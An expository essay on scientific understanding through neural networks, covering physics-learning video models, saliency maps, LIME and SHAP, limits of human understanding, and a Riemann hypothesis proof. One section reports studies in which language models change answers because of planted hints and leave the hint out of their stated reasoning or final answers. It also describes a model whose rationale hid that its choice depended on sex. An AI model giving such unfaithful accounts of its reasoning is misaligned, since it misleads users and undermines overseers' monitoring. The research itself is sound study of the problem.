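Besides the small addition network that learned a clock-like rule, there is good evidence of networks learning physical laws. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, adapted six video-generation models to show how a lamp hanging from a ceiling moves in an earthquake. The models were trained only to match 5,206 simulated videos, and nothing in the training stated a law of motion.

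The researchers then changed the cause halfway through 24 new videos by halving the shaking, stopping it or switching it to something else. This gave 63 altered cases unlike anything in training. The best model, Wan, followed 60 of them accurately, four others followed between 53 and 63, and the sixth followed 27.

A more demanding test used a subtle property of pendulums. Wide swings take slightly longer than narrow ones:

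*T* ≈ *T*₀(1 + *θ*²/16)

Here *T*₀ is the time for a very small swing and *θ* is the largest angle, in radians. The time grows by 7.1% as the largest angle increases from 10° to 60°. Effects of this order made up only 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement in the training videos. Yet when Li and colleagues showed the models two seconds of a free swing and had them continue the motion, five of the six came closer to a real pendulum than to one whose timing does not depend on *θ*.

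However, when the models were given only a still picture of a lamp held at an angle, just one of the six reproduced the effect, in three runs out of four. The model with the second most accurate motion overall left the lamp hanging in mid-air, as if there were no gravity. After two seconds of real swinging, it continued the motion correctly, so its difficulty was in starting the motion from a still picture. A network can apparently learn a law and still fail to apply it, so a single strange failure does not show that it has learned nothing.

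Freeborn describes two opposite reactions to such systems, that they must understand because they do so well and that they must lack understanding because they fail so badly. The conflict disappears if understanding comes in degrees. The video models reproduced the pendulum's timing, but when Li and colleagues had them show a rocking block, they missed the brief impacts.

### Telling a mechanism from a shortcut

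In ordinary test data, the cause and the shortcut occur together, so a network that relies on either one gets a good score. Researchers have to separate the two to find out which one the network uses.

| Test | Result if the network has learned the mechanism | Result if it has learned a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Change the surroundings but not the cause | Accuracy stays about the same | Accuracy falls |
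| Change the cause but not the surroundings | The output changes by the right amount | The output hardly changes, or changes wrongly |
| Leave the range of the training data | Errors grow slowly, if at all | Errors grow suddenly |
| Set a new task that depends on the same cause | A few examples are enough | Earlier training helps little |
| Alter the network's internal record of the cause | The output changes to match | There is no such record, or altering it has no consistent effect |

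None of the five tests is conclusive on its own. Accuracy can fall at a new hospital because the patients are different, and fine-tuning for a new task can damage the network or teach it the answer. But if a network passed all five, it would be hard to attribute its accuracy to shortcuts.

Some networks would fall in between. A network that fits ellipses to orbits would predict the paths of new planets well, because ellipses are a real feature of orbits, but it would go wrong if a passing star pulled a planet off course. Whether that counts as knowing how planets move depends on whether anyone needs predictions for such cases.

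Three of the tests also require people to already have some idea of the cause. Vafa and colleagues could test for Newton's law only because they knew it, and Liu and colleagues point out that researchers searching inside a network find only what they think to look for. When nobody has discovered the mechanism yet, people can still test the network in new surroundings and on new ranges of data. They might then have good evidence that it has found a lasting regularity, but still be unable to say what that regularity is.

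## Do explanations of opaque models tell the truth?

People who cannot test a network themselves often have to rely on an explanation of its output. A bank may tell an applicant which facts counted against her, or a hospital's software may mark the part of a scan that led to a diagnosis. These are usually post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the network has given its answer. Rudin objected that such explanations must sometimes be wrong, but that leaves open how often they are wrong and whether the errors matter for how people use the explanations.

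An explanation can also be true of a model but false about the world. For the pneumonia models, "this patient's score is low partly because she has asthma" would have been accurate, but it would have badly misled a doctor who took it as a fact about asthma.

### How the main methods work

For images, the usual explanation is a heat map. The simplest kind colours each pixel by its gradient, meaning how much the network's output would change if that pixel changed slightly. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes several refinements. SmoothGrad averages the maps for many noisy copies of the picture. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one.

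**LIME** approximates the network with a simple model that applies only to cases similar to the one being explained. For a loan applicant, it creates many altered versions of her application and has the network score them. It then fits a weighted sum to those scores, giving more influence to the versions closest to the original. If the simple model subtracts 18 points for each missed payment, the network does roughly the same for applications like hers.

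The result depends on what counts as "like hers". Suppose the network's score rises with income up to $50,000 and then stays flat. For an applicant who earns $55,000, income will seem to matter if LIME varies it by $20,000, but not if LIME varies it by $2,000. LIME also samples the versions at random, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists unstable explanations among LIME's drawbacks.

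**Shapley values** come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. SHAP, the best-known version for machine learning, treats the facts about a person as the team and the model's output as the winnings. Suppose a network gives an applicant a score of 60. With neither her income nor her age it would give 10, with income only 30, and with age only 20. What each fact adds depends on which comes first, so the method averages over the possible orders:

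| Order | Income adds | Age adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then age | 30 − 10 = 20 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| Age, then income | 60 − 20 = 40 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

The two averages add up to 50, the difference between 10 and 60. With 20 facts there are about 2.4 quintillion possible orders, so software often estimates the averages from a sample of them.

This divides up the model's output but does not identify causes in the world. The 30 points credited to income do not mean that a pay rise would make the applicant more likely to repay. They do not even match the effect of leaving her income out, which would lower the score by 40 points, to 20.

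It is also unclear what "without her income" means, because a network cannot leave an input blank. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe two common ways to fill the gap. The software can use the incomes of people in general, or only those of people who share the applicant's other features. The choice can change how much credit each feature gets. For example, a network might ignore age and give 100 to high incomes and 0 to low ones. If half the applicants are older with high incomes and half are younger with low ones, an older applicant scores 100, which is 50 above average. The first method credits all 50 points to income. The second credits 25 to income and 25 to age, because her age reveals her income.

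### Heat maps of networks that had learned nothing

A heat map that highlights the bird in a picture can look convincing even if it depends little on what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues tested for this by replacing the weights of trained networks with random values, layer by layer from the output end, until nothing learned was left. A map that explains the network should change as the weights are replaced. Maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, a method that works with a late layer of the network, did change, but those from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM hardly changed.

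In another test, the researchers trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels. These networks memorised the labels but could only guess on new pictures. Guided BackProp still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had recognised it. The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a network. A visible outline of a bird is therefore poor evidence that a map explains the network's decision.

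*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results of the test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* depend on the pictures used, so they do not settle which methods are sound. When each picture contained two objects and only one determined the right label, Guided BackProp highlighted that object for the trained network and produced a visibly different map for a network with random weights. When a picture contains a single object, a map has little else to highlight, so the original test may have been too harsh on some methods. Passing either test shows only that a map depends on the network.

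### When methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who explain models as part of their job. Twenty-one said they had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One had found that a bankruptcy counted towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

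The team then compared six methods on four datasets and found that agreement varied widely. LIME and a version of SHAP ranked patches of photographs similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, but the rankings of single pixels from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001. On news texts, most pairs of methods agreed on the position of fewer than 10% of the 11 most important words. The researchers also showed people conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know how to choose.

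Later work has found similar conflicts. In a study of credit risk, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, but LIME's top feature, home ownership, ranked eleventh under SHAP. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports that recoding a numerical feature into bands materially changed the SHAP values for a large majority of cases, although the predicted class changed in only 0.8% to 5.8% of them.

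Sarpong and Commey argue that some of these conflicts arise because the methods answer different questions, not because of errors. Every method makes assumptions, and they want researchers to report theirs. This is a fair defence of the methods, but a rejected applicant usually has one particular question and needs to know whether the explanation answers it.

Scientists who hope to learn about the world from these explanations face a further difficulty. According to *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), different kinds of model can make the same predictions even though their explanations differ on which features mattered. Each explanation may be true of its own model, and the predictions give no reason to prefer one.

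### A theorem about what attributions can reveal

The applicant probably wants to know what she could change to get the loan. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proved that she cannot rely on SHAP or Integrated Gradients to find this out. The theorem applies to every method that is both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if the points it assigns add up to the difference between this output and the average output for some comparison group. It is linear if, whenever a model just adds up separate contributions, each feature gets the points it would get on its own.

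Suppose two banks score people on income alone. Both give an applicant who earns $40,000 a score of 60, and both give the comparison group an average of 50. A complete method, meaning one whose attributions add up to the difference between her score and the average, must assign +10 to income at both banks. But at one bank her score would rise if she earned a little more, and at the other it would fall. The averages still match because the banks treat incomes far from hers differently. She therefore cannot tell from the +10 whether earning a little more would raise or lower her score.

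The theorem generalises this. Take any two ways a model might behave near the applicant, such as rising and falling with income. Someone who sees only the points has to decide which kind of model produced them. Let *a* be the chance of a correct decision that holds for every model of the first kind, and *b* the same for the second. Then

*a* + *b* ≤ 1

A coin toss already reaches 1, and a perfect method would reach 2.

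The proof needs two assumptions. The feature must be able to vary around the applicant's value, with some of the comparison group outside that range. The possible models must also be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near her with different behaviour elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks are.

The theorem does not rule out all reliable explanations. For linear models, most methods give the right answer. Plain gradients are reliable for small enough changes, and the theorem does not cover LIME. Someone who knows more about how training shaped the model might also do better.

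The theorem shows that misleading models exist, but training may rarely produce them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing, both at finding which way to change a feature and at detecting whether it mattered at all. LIME and gradients sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

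These errors could affect real decisions. One research team used Shapley values to judge eligibility rules for clinical trials, and took values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the trial's result. But a feature can have a Shapley value of zero and still change the output. A simple alternative is to run the model again with a different input. A bank that wants to tell the applicant whether $45,000 would be enough can enter $45,000 and look at the score.

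### Whether explanations improve decisions

On average, explanations added little to AI advice alone in the earlier experiments that Haag (2026) pooled in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (XAI stands for explainable AI). People who received advice with explanations did better than people without any AI. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Even the small benefit of adding explanations may be exaggerated, because studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. These results offer only weak support for the idea that people decide better with a flawed explanation than with none.

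The results look better in medical imaging. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that explanations raised clinicians' trust in 24 of 33 assessments and improved diagnosis in 23 of 34 studies. However, these counts don't show how large the gains were or whether the explanations caused them. In one neurosurgical study, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included heat maps, but the AI's advice alone may have produced that improvement.

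Accuracy can also rise just because people trust the model more. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and a doctor accepts 70% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. She will be right 62 times: 56 times by accepting right answers and 6 times by rejecting wrong ones. If a reassuring explanation makes her accept 80% of each, she will be right 68 times, although she is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the model were usually wrong about a group of patients, the same explanation would make her less accurate.

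Good studies therefore deliberately include wrong advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes one in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. In some other studies it reviews, clinicians relied too much on the AI, especially when they found the explanations very reassuring or were short of time. Written explanations may carry a particular risk because, according to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people tend to believe long, plausible-sounding ones without checking the reasoning closely.

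### The reasons language models give

Language models are very good at producing plausible text, including reasons for their own answers. Many now write a **chain of thought**, a series of steps before the answer. These steps can influence the answer, but they don't necessarily describe how the model reached it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which added 36 and 59 partly by looking up the sum of "something near 36" and "something near 60", but its explanation was that it had added the digits and carried the one.

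Researchers often test a model's stated reasoning by planting a hint. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran this test on three small models. For every model, type of hint and set of questions, the reasoning left out the hint in at least 80% of the switched answers.

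Models trained to reason at length do better, though unevenly. Cornish and Rogers gave one of them, DeepSeek-R1, 445 logic puzzles. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that it mentioned 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on standard questions with nothing planted in them. One sign is that a model argues for the same answer to two questions that contradict each other.

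Young tested 12 reasoning models with public weights by giving them hints that pointed to wrong answers. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. It was 79.4% for hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% for hints presented as the model's own earlier answer. These figures are approximate, since a second way of judging the same texts gave 82.6% overall.

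Most acknowledgements were in the reasoning, which users may never read. A rough keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

The results also depend on how the information reaches the model. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 models opinion questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with clues to the user's views. When a model tailored its answer to the user, its reasoning mentioned that decision less often if the clue came from a tool, such as an email search, than if the same text was in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across all 15 models. Models that work as agents get much of their information through tools, so tests that put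 hints in the question may make their reasoning look more faithful than it is.

Many researchers rely on models' stated reasoning anyway. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. It classified 217 of them as making central claims that depend on the written reasoning being faithful. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests.

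### Telling simplification from deception

Zaman and Srivastava reply that an explanation can be incomplete without being unfaithful. No short text can report everything in a computation with billions of steps. When the written reasoning left out the hint, they replaced that reasoning with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, so the written steps had played some part. When they let one model try 16 times, it mentioned the professor at least once in about 90% of cases.

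The second result is weaker than it sounds, because a user normally sees only one try. A model that mentions the professor in only 13% of tries would do so at least once in 16 tries about 89% of the time. For two other kinds of hint, extra tries made little difference.

The general point about incompleteness is right, however, and it also applies to heat maps and LIME. Scientists simplify in the same way when they treat gas molecules as taking up no space. Barez and colleagues accept this defence, which they take from the philosopher Will Fleisher. They hold that a faithful explanation can be an idealised model of the computation if it includes all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they are related.

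People can test an explanation by varying what it leaves out and seeing whether the output changes. If it does, the explanation is misleading, whether or not anyone meant to deceive; otherwise, it is a simplification. For example, the simple gas law leaves out the size of gas molecules, which makes almost no difference at ordinary pressures but causes the law to fail at very high pressures. Chains of thought that omit a decisive hint fail this test, because adding the hint changed the answer.

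Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned a similar idea into a measurement. If an explanation captures what drives a model's answers, it should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. They asked 18 language models about patients, employees and moral dilemmas, and had five other models predict the answers to slightly altered cases, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

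(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the score is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that its explanations contained some information about it that the other models lacked.

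But 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the altered case wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It stayed on course, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. The stated principle was simple and sounded reasonable, but the model's choice depended on the victims' sex, which its explanation had left out.

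People usually want a justification, according to Müller, and an explanation that passes such tests may still not give them one. A loan applicant who is shown that the network's output depended on her postcode learns why the bank refused her, but not whether it had a good reason.

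## Is anything beyond human understanding in principle?

Some explanations of a model are bad because the method that produced them is bad, but others may be bad because nothing true about the model is short or simple enough for a person to take in. Humphreys's essential opacity is close to this idea, but it concerns what people can do in practice. A stronger claim is that people could never understand some truths, whatever they did. Philosophers have debated this claim for decades, mostly in relation to consciousness, and several results in mathematics and computer science also bear on it.

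### Closed minds

In his 1989 article *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, the philosopher Colin McGinn calls a mind cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that theory. A monkey can grasp things that a rat cannot, and people can grasp things that a monkey cannot, such as electrons, which are real even though monkeys cannot understand them. McGinn sees no reason why this series should end with a species that can understand everything.

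McGinn also imagines a mind that can form ideas only of what it has perceived, which is how Hume thought human minds work. Such a mind could never form the idea of an atom. It might still notice that sugar dissolves in water and sand does not, and wonder why, but it could never understand the reason, even though the explanation is a natural one. He thinks people are in this position when they ask how the brain produces consciousness.

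McGinn admits that the comparison with animals shows only that closure is possible, so he gives reasons specific to consciousness. One concerns bats, which navigate by echoes. A theory of how brains produce experience would have to cover the bat's experience, and he argues that nobody could understand that part of the theory without grasping what the experience is like. If people can't grasp that, the theory is closed to them. In *The Brain and its Boundaries*, a hostile review of McGinn's book, Dennett (1991) replies that McGinn just assumes that people cannot conceive of the bat's experience.

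The linguist Noam Chomsky argues more generally, in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (2014), that whatever gives an organism its abilities also limits them. The genes that let a human embryo grow arms prevent it from growing wings. Rats cannot be trained to run a maze that depends on prime numbers, and Chomsky considers it a truism that human thought has limits of the same kind. He divides what people do not know into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they are not.

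The philosopher Jerry Fodor went further, according to *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020). He held that any finite thinking system has a built-in structure that limits what it can represent, so there must be thoughts that people are "unequipped to think". His argument does not depend on evolution and would also apply to a neural network. People and networks might each have thoughts that the other could not.

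These arguments make it plausible that human understanding has a limit, but they do not establish where it lies. Dennett also points out that the monkey in the animal examples is not baffled by electrons, because it cannot understand the question either. He wants a clear example of a creature that understands a question but could never understand the answer. McGinn's perception-bound mind would qualify, but it is imaginary. People can ask why AlphaZero withdrew its queen, so in that respect they differ from the monkey.

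### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch rejects closure altogether. The forum post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes his reply, in *The Beginning of Infinity*, to the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human understanding just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if human brains lack only speed and memory, computers can supply both, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If they lack something that no machine could supply, he argues, then part of the world cannot be explained, and he regards believing that as no better than believing in Greek gods.

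Deutsch claims only that there is no point past which understanding cannot improve, not that anyone will understand everything. In an interview for Conversations with Tyler (2021), the economist Tyler Cowen said he was sure he could never understand the distribution of the prime numbers. Deutsch answered that nobody fully understands anything in that sense.

Deutsch's comparison with gods is the weaker half of his dilemma. Monkeys cannot understand electrons, though electrons are not supernatural, and there could likewise be natural things that people cannot understand. To rule this out, Deutsch needs the other half, which is that people could work out anything another mind can by running the same computation with enough paper or machinery.

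Several replies to the forum post dispute this step because carrying out a computation is not the same as understanding it. One commenter says a kindergartner could learn the symbol manipulations of Boolean logic, the logic on which computers run, without knowing what they were for. Similarly, the person who worked through 20,100 multiplications to check a loan decision did not come to understand it. Deutsch could answer that he means explanation, not calculation, but then the fact that brains and computers can run the same programs would no longer show that people can understand whatever another mind can.

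Chomsky objects that a series can be infinite and still leave things out. English, for example, has infinitely many sentences but does not include the sentences of Greek. Likewise, people might go on finding better explanations forever without reaching certain ones. Dennett had already asked, in reply to Chomsky, why people who can understand infinitely many sentences could not understand the ones that solve the problem of consciousness. The answer depends on whether people could learn the concepts in those sentences, which is the point in dispute.

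### Theories that people can use but not picture

Boudry and colleagues think that McGinn and Chomsky treat two different failures as one. People might be unable to produce a true theory of something, or they might have the theory but be unable to imagine what it describes. Nobody can picture a tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, but it is easy to count its corners and edges. Each corner has four coordinates that are either 0 or 1, so there are 2⁴ = 16 corners. Four edges meet at each corner and each edge joins two corners, so there are 16 × 4 / 2 = 32 edges. Similarly, engineers allow for the curvature of space-time in satellite navigation although they cannot picture it.

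In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) use this distinction against McGinn. He concludes that people cannot reach the true theory of consciousness, but much of his evidence is that they find the subject bewildering. Quantum mechanics is bewildering too, yet physicists managed to develop it, and its predictions are extremely accurate.

Gravity is an older example. Newton considered it absurd that one body could act on another across empty space, and his contemporaries agreed, because to them understanding meant showing how parts push on each other. According to Chomsky, later physicists left the absurdity in place and stopped trying to make the world itself intelligible, settling for theories they could understand. He sees this as a sign that people had reached a limit of their understanding. Boudry and colleagues are more optimistic, and note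 that ideas that once seemed bizarre, such as a moving Earth, became familiar with use.

Boudry and colleagues also think it is a mistake to judge human limits by a single brain without tools. Alien scientists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago might have concluded that humans, having evolved among slow, medium-sized objects, would never understand curved space. Human brains have hardly changed since, but people invented mathematics and instruments and learned to divide the work. Practice also matters, since experts in quantum mechanics often sense that a result is wrong before doing the calculation, while beginners can only trust it. Boudry and colleagues therefore expect science to become gradually harder, with each advance taking more effort than the last, rather than to stop at a fixed limit. They want anyone who claims that a problem is beyond human understanding to show that no combination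 of tools, including future ones, could help.

Nobody could meet that demand, so it mostly determines who has the burden of proof. Boudry and colleagues accept that humans may never understand some things, and say only that it is premature to declare any particular thing beyond understanding.

Their optimism also fits quantum mechanics better than it fits neural networks. Vlerick and Boudry define representing as translating properties of the world into an intelligible medium. Physicists can write the equations of quantum mechanics on a blackboard and rearrange them. A network's weights may predict the shape of a protein, but nobody can rework them by hand in a comparable way. The history of physics suggests that people can get used to a strange theory once they have it in a compact notation, but such a notation may not exist for everything a network has learned.

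### Patterns with no short description

Mathematicians can say something exact about this, because they can count descriptions. Take all strings of 20 zeros and ones. There are 2²⁰ of them, or 1,048,576. Now fix any language for describing strings in zeros and ones, such as a programming language, and ask how many of the strings have a description at least 10 bits shorter than themselves. Such a description has at most 10 bits. There is one description of length 0, two of length 1, four of length 2 and so on, which makes

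1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁰ = 2,047

Each description picks out at most one string, so at most 2,047 of the 1,048,576 strings, fewer than 1 in 512, can be shortened by 10 bits or more. The same limit holds for strings of any length *n*, because there are 2^*n* strings and only 2^(*n*−9) − 1 descriptions that are short enough. For a saving of at least 20 bits, the limit falls to about 1 in 524,000.

Most possible patterns have no description much shorter than a full list of the data. If a theory has to be shorter than the data it covers, most patterns have no theory. This seems to support Weinberger's view that the world is too detailed for human laws.

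The count is much weaker support than it seems, because it treats every string as equally likely, as if coin tosses had produced it, while scientists study data that physical processes produced. For example, a few numbers describe the orbit that produces a million positions of Mars. A network can't predict the next toss of a fair coin, so if it predicts new cases well, its data contained a regularity and were not among the patternless strings that make up nearly all of the count. Patternless strings also don't show a limit specific to humans, since they have no shorter description for any mind to find.

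Some patterns, however, could fall between the patternless string and the orbit of Mars, with a shortest description that is far shorter than the data but still far too long for a person to understand. A network with a billion weights may be much smaller than the data it was trained on, but reading those weights at one per second, without sleeping, would take about 32 years. The counting argument does not show how many of the patterns that interest scientists are like this.

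It is also hard to know when a pattern has no short description. The first million digits of π look random, but a program of a few lines can print them. Mathematical proof is of limited help. Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that, for any fixed set of consistent axioms, there is a length L such that no one can use those axioms to prove, for any particular string, that its shortest description is longer than L. When nobody has found a short account of what a network learned, there may be none, or people may have missed it.

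### Processes with no shortcut

A process can have a very short description and still produce results that are impossible to foresee. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram has emphasised one such process, called rule 30. It starts with a row of cells that are all white except for one black cell, and each new row is determined by the row above. If the cell directly above a new cell and the one to the right of that are both white, the new cell takes the colour of the cell above and to the left. Otherwise, it takes the opposite of that cell's colour. The single black cell becomes three black cells, which in the next row become two black, two white and one black. After a few hundred rows, much of the pattern looks random.

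Another rule makes a cell black whenever any of the three cells above it is black. Starting from a single black cell, the black block grows by one cell on each side in every row, so we can calculate that it will be 2,000,001 cells wide after a million rows without drawing them. In *A New Kind of Science*, a retrospective on his book of the same name, Wolfram argues that rule 30 allows no such shortcut. If its computation is as sophisticated as anything a brain or a mathematical theory can do, the only way to learn the result is to go through the steps. He calls this **computational irreducibility**.

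Wolfram strongly suspects that irreducibility is behind most of the complex behaviour in nature, according to Wolfram Science, the book's website, but this is a conjecture. If it is true, irreducibility would limit prediction more than understanding, since a child can understand rule 30 completely. It would also apply equally to every mind, and Wolfram says in *Can AI Solve Science?* that AI cannot get round it either.

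Scientists seldom need every step anyway. An office contains about 10²⁵ air molecules, according to *Prediction* (2010), and nobody can say where one of them will be after a few collisions, but a thermometer gives the temperature of the room. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, showed that people can sometimes make predictions without following every step even for processes of Wolfram's kind. They treated blocks of cells as single units and threw away some of the detail. Rule 110, which is related to rule 30 and is known to be irreducible, then became relatively simple and predictable. Wolfram agrees that every irreducible process has infinitely many "pockets" about which people can say something quickly. The difficulty is finding pockets that answer the question somebody is asking.

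The same may hold for training neural networks, which Stein and Raidl treat as a complex system. They distinguish the exact path of each weight from coarser features, such as how quickly training settles down. Training the network may be the only way to get its final weights, but researchers may still find laws for the coarser features.

In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, Wolfram describes science as translating nature's computations into stories that people can follow. He thinks almost all complex systems, including other minds, are equally sophisticated, so he expects that a translation between any two of them exists in principle. He leaves open whether a human mind could make such a translation in practice and still be a human mind.

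### Hard questions about a single decision

Explaining one refused loan doesn't require a complete account of the network, but even narrow questions like this can be hard to answer. In 2020 the computer scientist Pablo Barceló and colleagues compared three kinds of model that take yes-or-no facts and give a yes-or-no decision. "Fast" in the table means that a known method stays practical as the model grows. "Hard" means that no such method works for every model, unless most computer scientists are wrong about what computers can do efficiently.

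| Question | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| How few facts would have to change to reverse the decision? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Do these particular facts settle it, whatever the others are? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of facts that settles it? | Fast | Hard | Harder still |
| How many ways of filling in the other facts give the same decision? | Hard | Fast | Hard |

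The top row is the easiest to follow. A linear model adds up points. Suppose an applicant is 12 points short and could gain 7, 6, 4 or 1 points by changing single facts. She takes the largest gains first and finds that two changes are enough. A decision tree is a flowchart of questions. For each endpoint marked "approve", she can count how many of the answers leading there differ from hers, then choose the endpoint with the fewest differences.

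Neither method works for a network, because its units can act as the logical operations "and", "or" and "not". An engineer could build a network that approves an application only if the facts in it solve a certain logic puzzle. Finding a change that reverses a refusal would then mean solving the puzzle. With 100 facts, there are about 19 trillion ways to change ten or fewer of them, and trying them all at a million a second would take about 225 days. Trying every combination of the 100 facts at that rate would take far longer than the age of the universe.

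The table only partly supports Rudin's case for readable models. Trees and linear models each have a question that is computationally hard to answer, so "interpretable" does not mean that every explanation is easy to compute.

The results also describe the worst case. Software may deal quickly with many networks trained on loan records, which do not encode logic puzzles. The hard questions are hard for computers too, so the difficulty has little to do with the human mind. The answer may also be very simple once found. Anyone can understand "You would have got the loan with one missed payment fewer and a longer tenancy", and the bank can confirm it by running the network once more. Confirming that no single change would have been enough is much harder when the network uses many facts with many possible values. With 100 yes-or-no facts it takes only 100 runs, but ruling out every set of nine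 changes would take nearly two trillion.

### Never, not in a lifetime, or not yet

"Nobody can understand this network" may mean that no person ever could, that no person could in a lifetime, or that nobody has so far. People often offer evidence for one of these claims as if it supported another.

McGinn, Chomsky and Fodor argue that humans can never understand some truths. They give good reason to think such truths may exist, but they don't prove that any particular truth is one of them. What a network has learned is not an obvious candidate. Its builders can inspect and alter every part of the network, which nobody can do with the link between brain and experience, and they have already explained parts of several networks. Still, a pattern that people can fully inspect could involve a concept that no human mind can form. Deutsch has not ruled that out, because he has shown at most that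 people could carry out the computation.

The mathematical arguments apply to any mind or machine, so they do not support the claim that humans in particular could never understand something. Combined with human slowness, they do support the weaker claim that humans could not understand some things within a lifetime. The 32 years of reading and Humphreys's essential opacity are both limits of this weaker kind. In Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite?*, Rees guesses that very complex systems such as brains will be the first things humans cannot understand, and their size alone might be enough to prevent it.

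Limits of this kind can shift, but dividing the work among more people is not always enough. A thousand people could read the billion weights in under two weeks, but like de Prony's calculators, each would know only a small part of the whole. A better description helps more. The network that adds numbers and takes remainders looked like a mass of weights until Nanda and colleagues reduced its procedure to a few lines of trigonometry.

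Past failure to understand something shows only that people haven't understood it yet. How strongly it suggests that they will keep failing depends on how long and how hard they have tried. Eye specialists looked at retinas for whole careers without noticing a difference between men's and women's, then learned to see some of it in 15 minutes. Mathematicians have hardly tried to understand a machine-made proof that they have had for only a few weeks.

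## The Riemann hypothesis proof of 2026: checked first, understood later

As early as 1976, mathematicians faced a famous proof that nobody could read through. Appel and Haken had reduced the four-colour theorem to nearly 2,000 configurations, which a computer took more than a thousand hours to check. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting this proof changed what counts as a proof. A mathematician could survey a traditional proof from beginning to end, but people believed one step of this one because they trusted a machine. He imagined Martian mathematicians whose greatest colleague, Simon, starts leaving out long proofs and just reports that he has checked them, until the others accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought that relying on a computer was much the same, although people had better evidence that computers were reliable. Another philosopher,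 Paul Teller, replied that people survey a proof to find out whether it is one, so a new way of checking need not change what a proof is.

The next famous case was the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal-sized balls fills a larger share of space than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that included about three gigabytes of programs and data. After years of checking, the referees said they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not check all the calculations. Hales then led a team that rewrote the proof so that a computer could check all its logic, finishing in 2014.

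In both cases the authors understood the overall argument and left the lengthy calculations to the machine. But in November 2026, computers verified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that its author did not yet fully understand.

### The hypothesis and the checker

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is the conjecture that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function (the inputs that make it zero, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on) have real part 1/2. The proof assistant Lean checks a proof with a small program called the kernel, which accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules.

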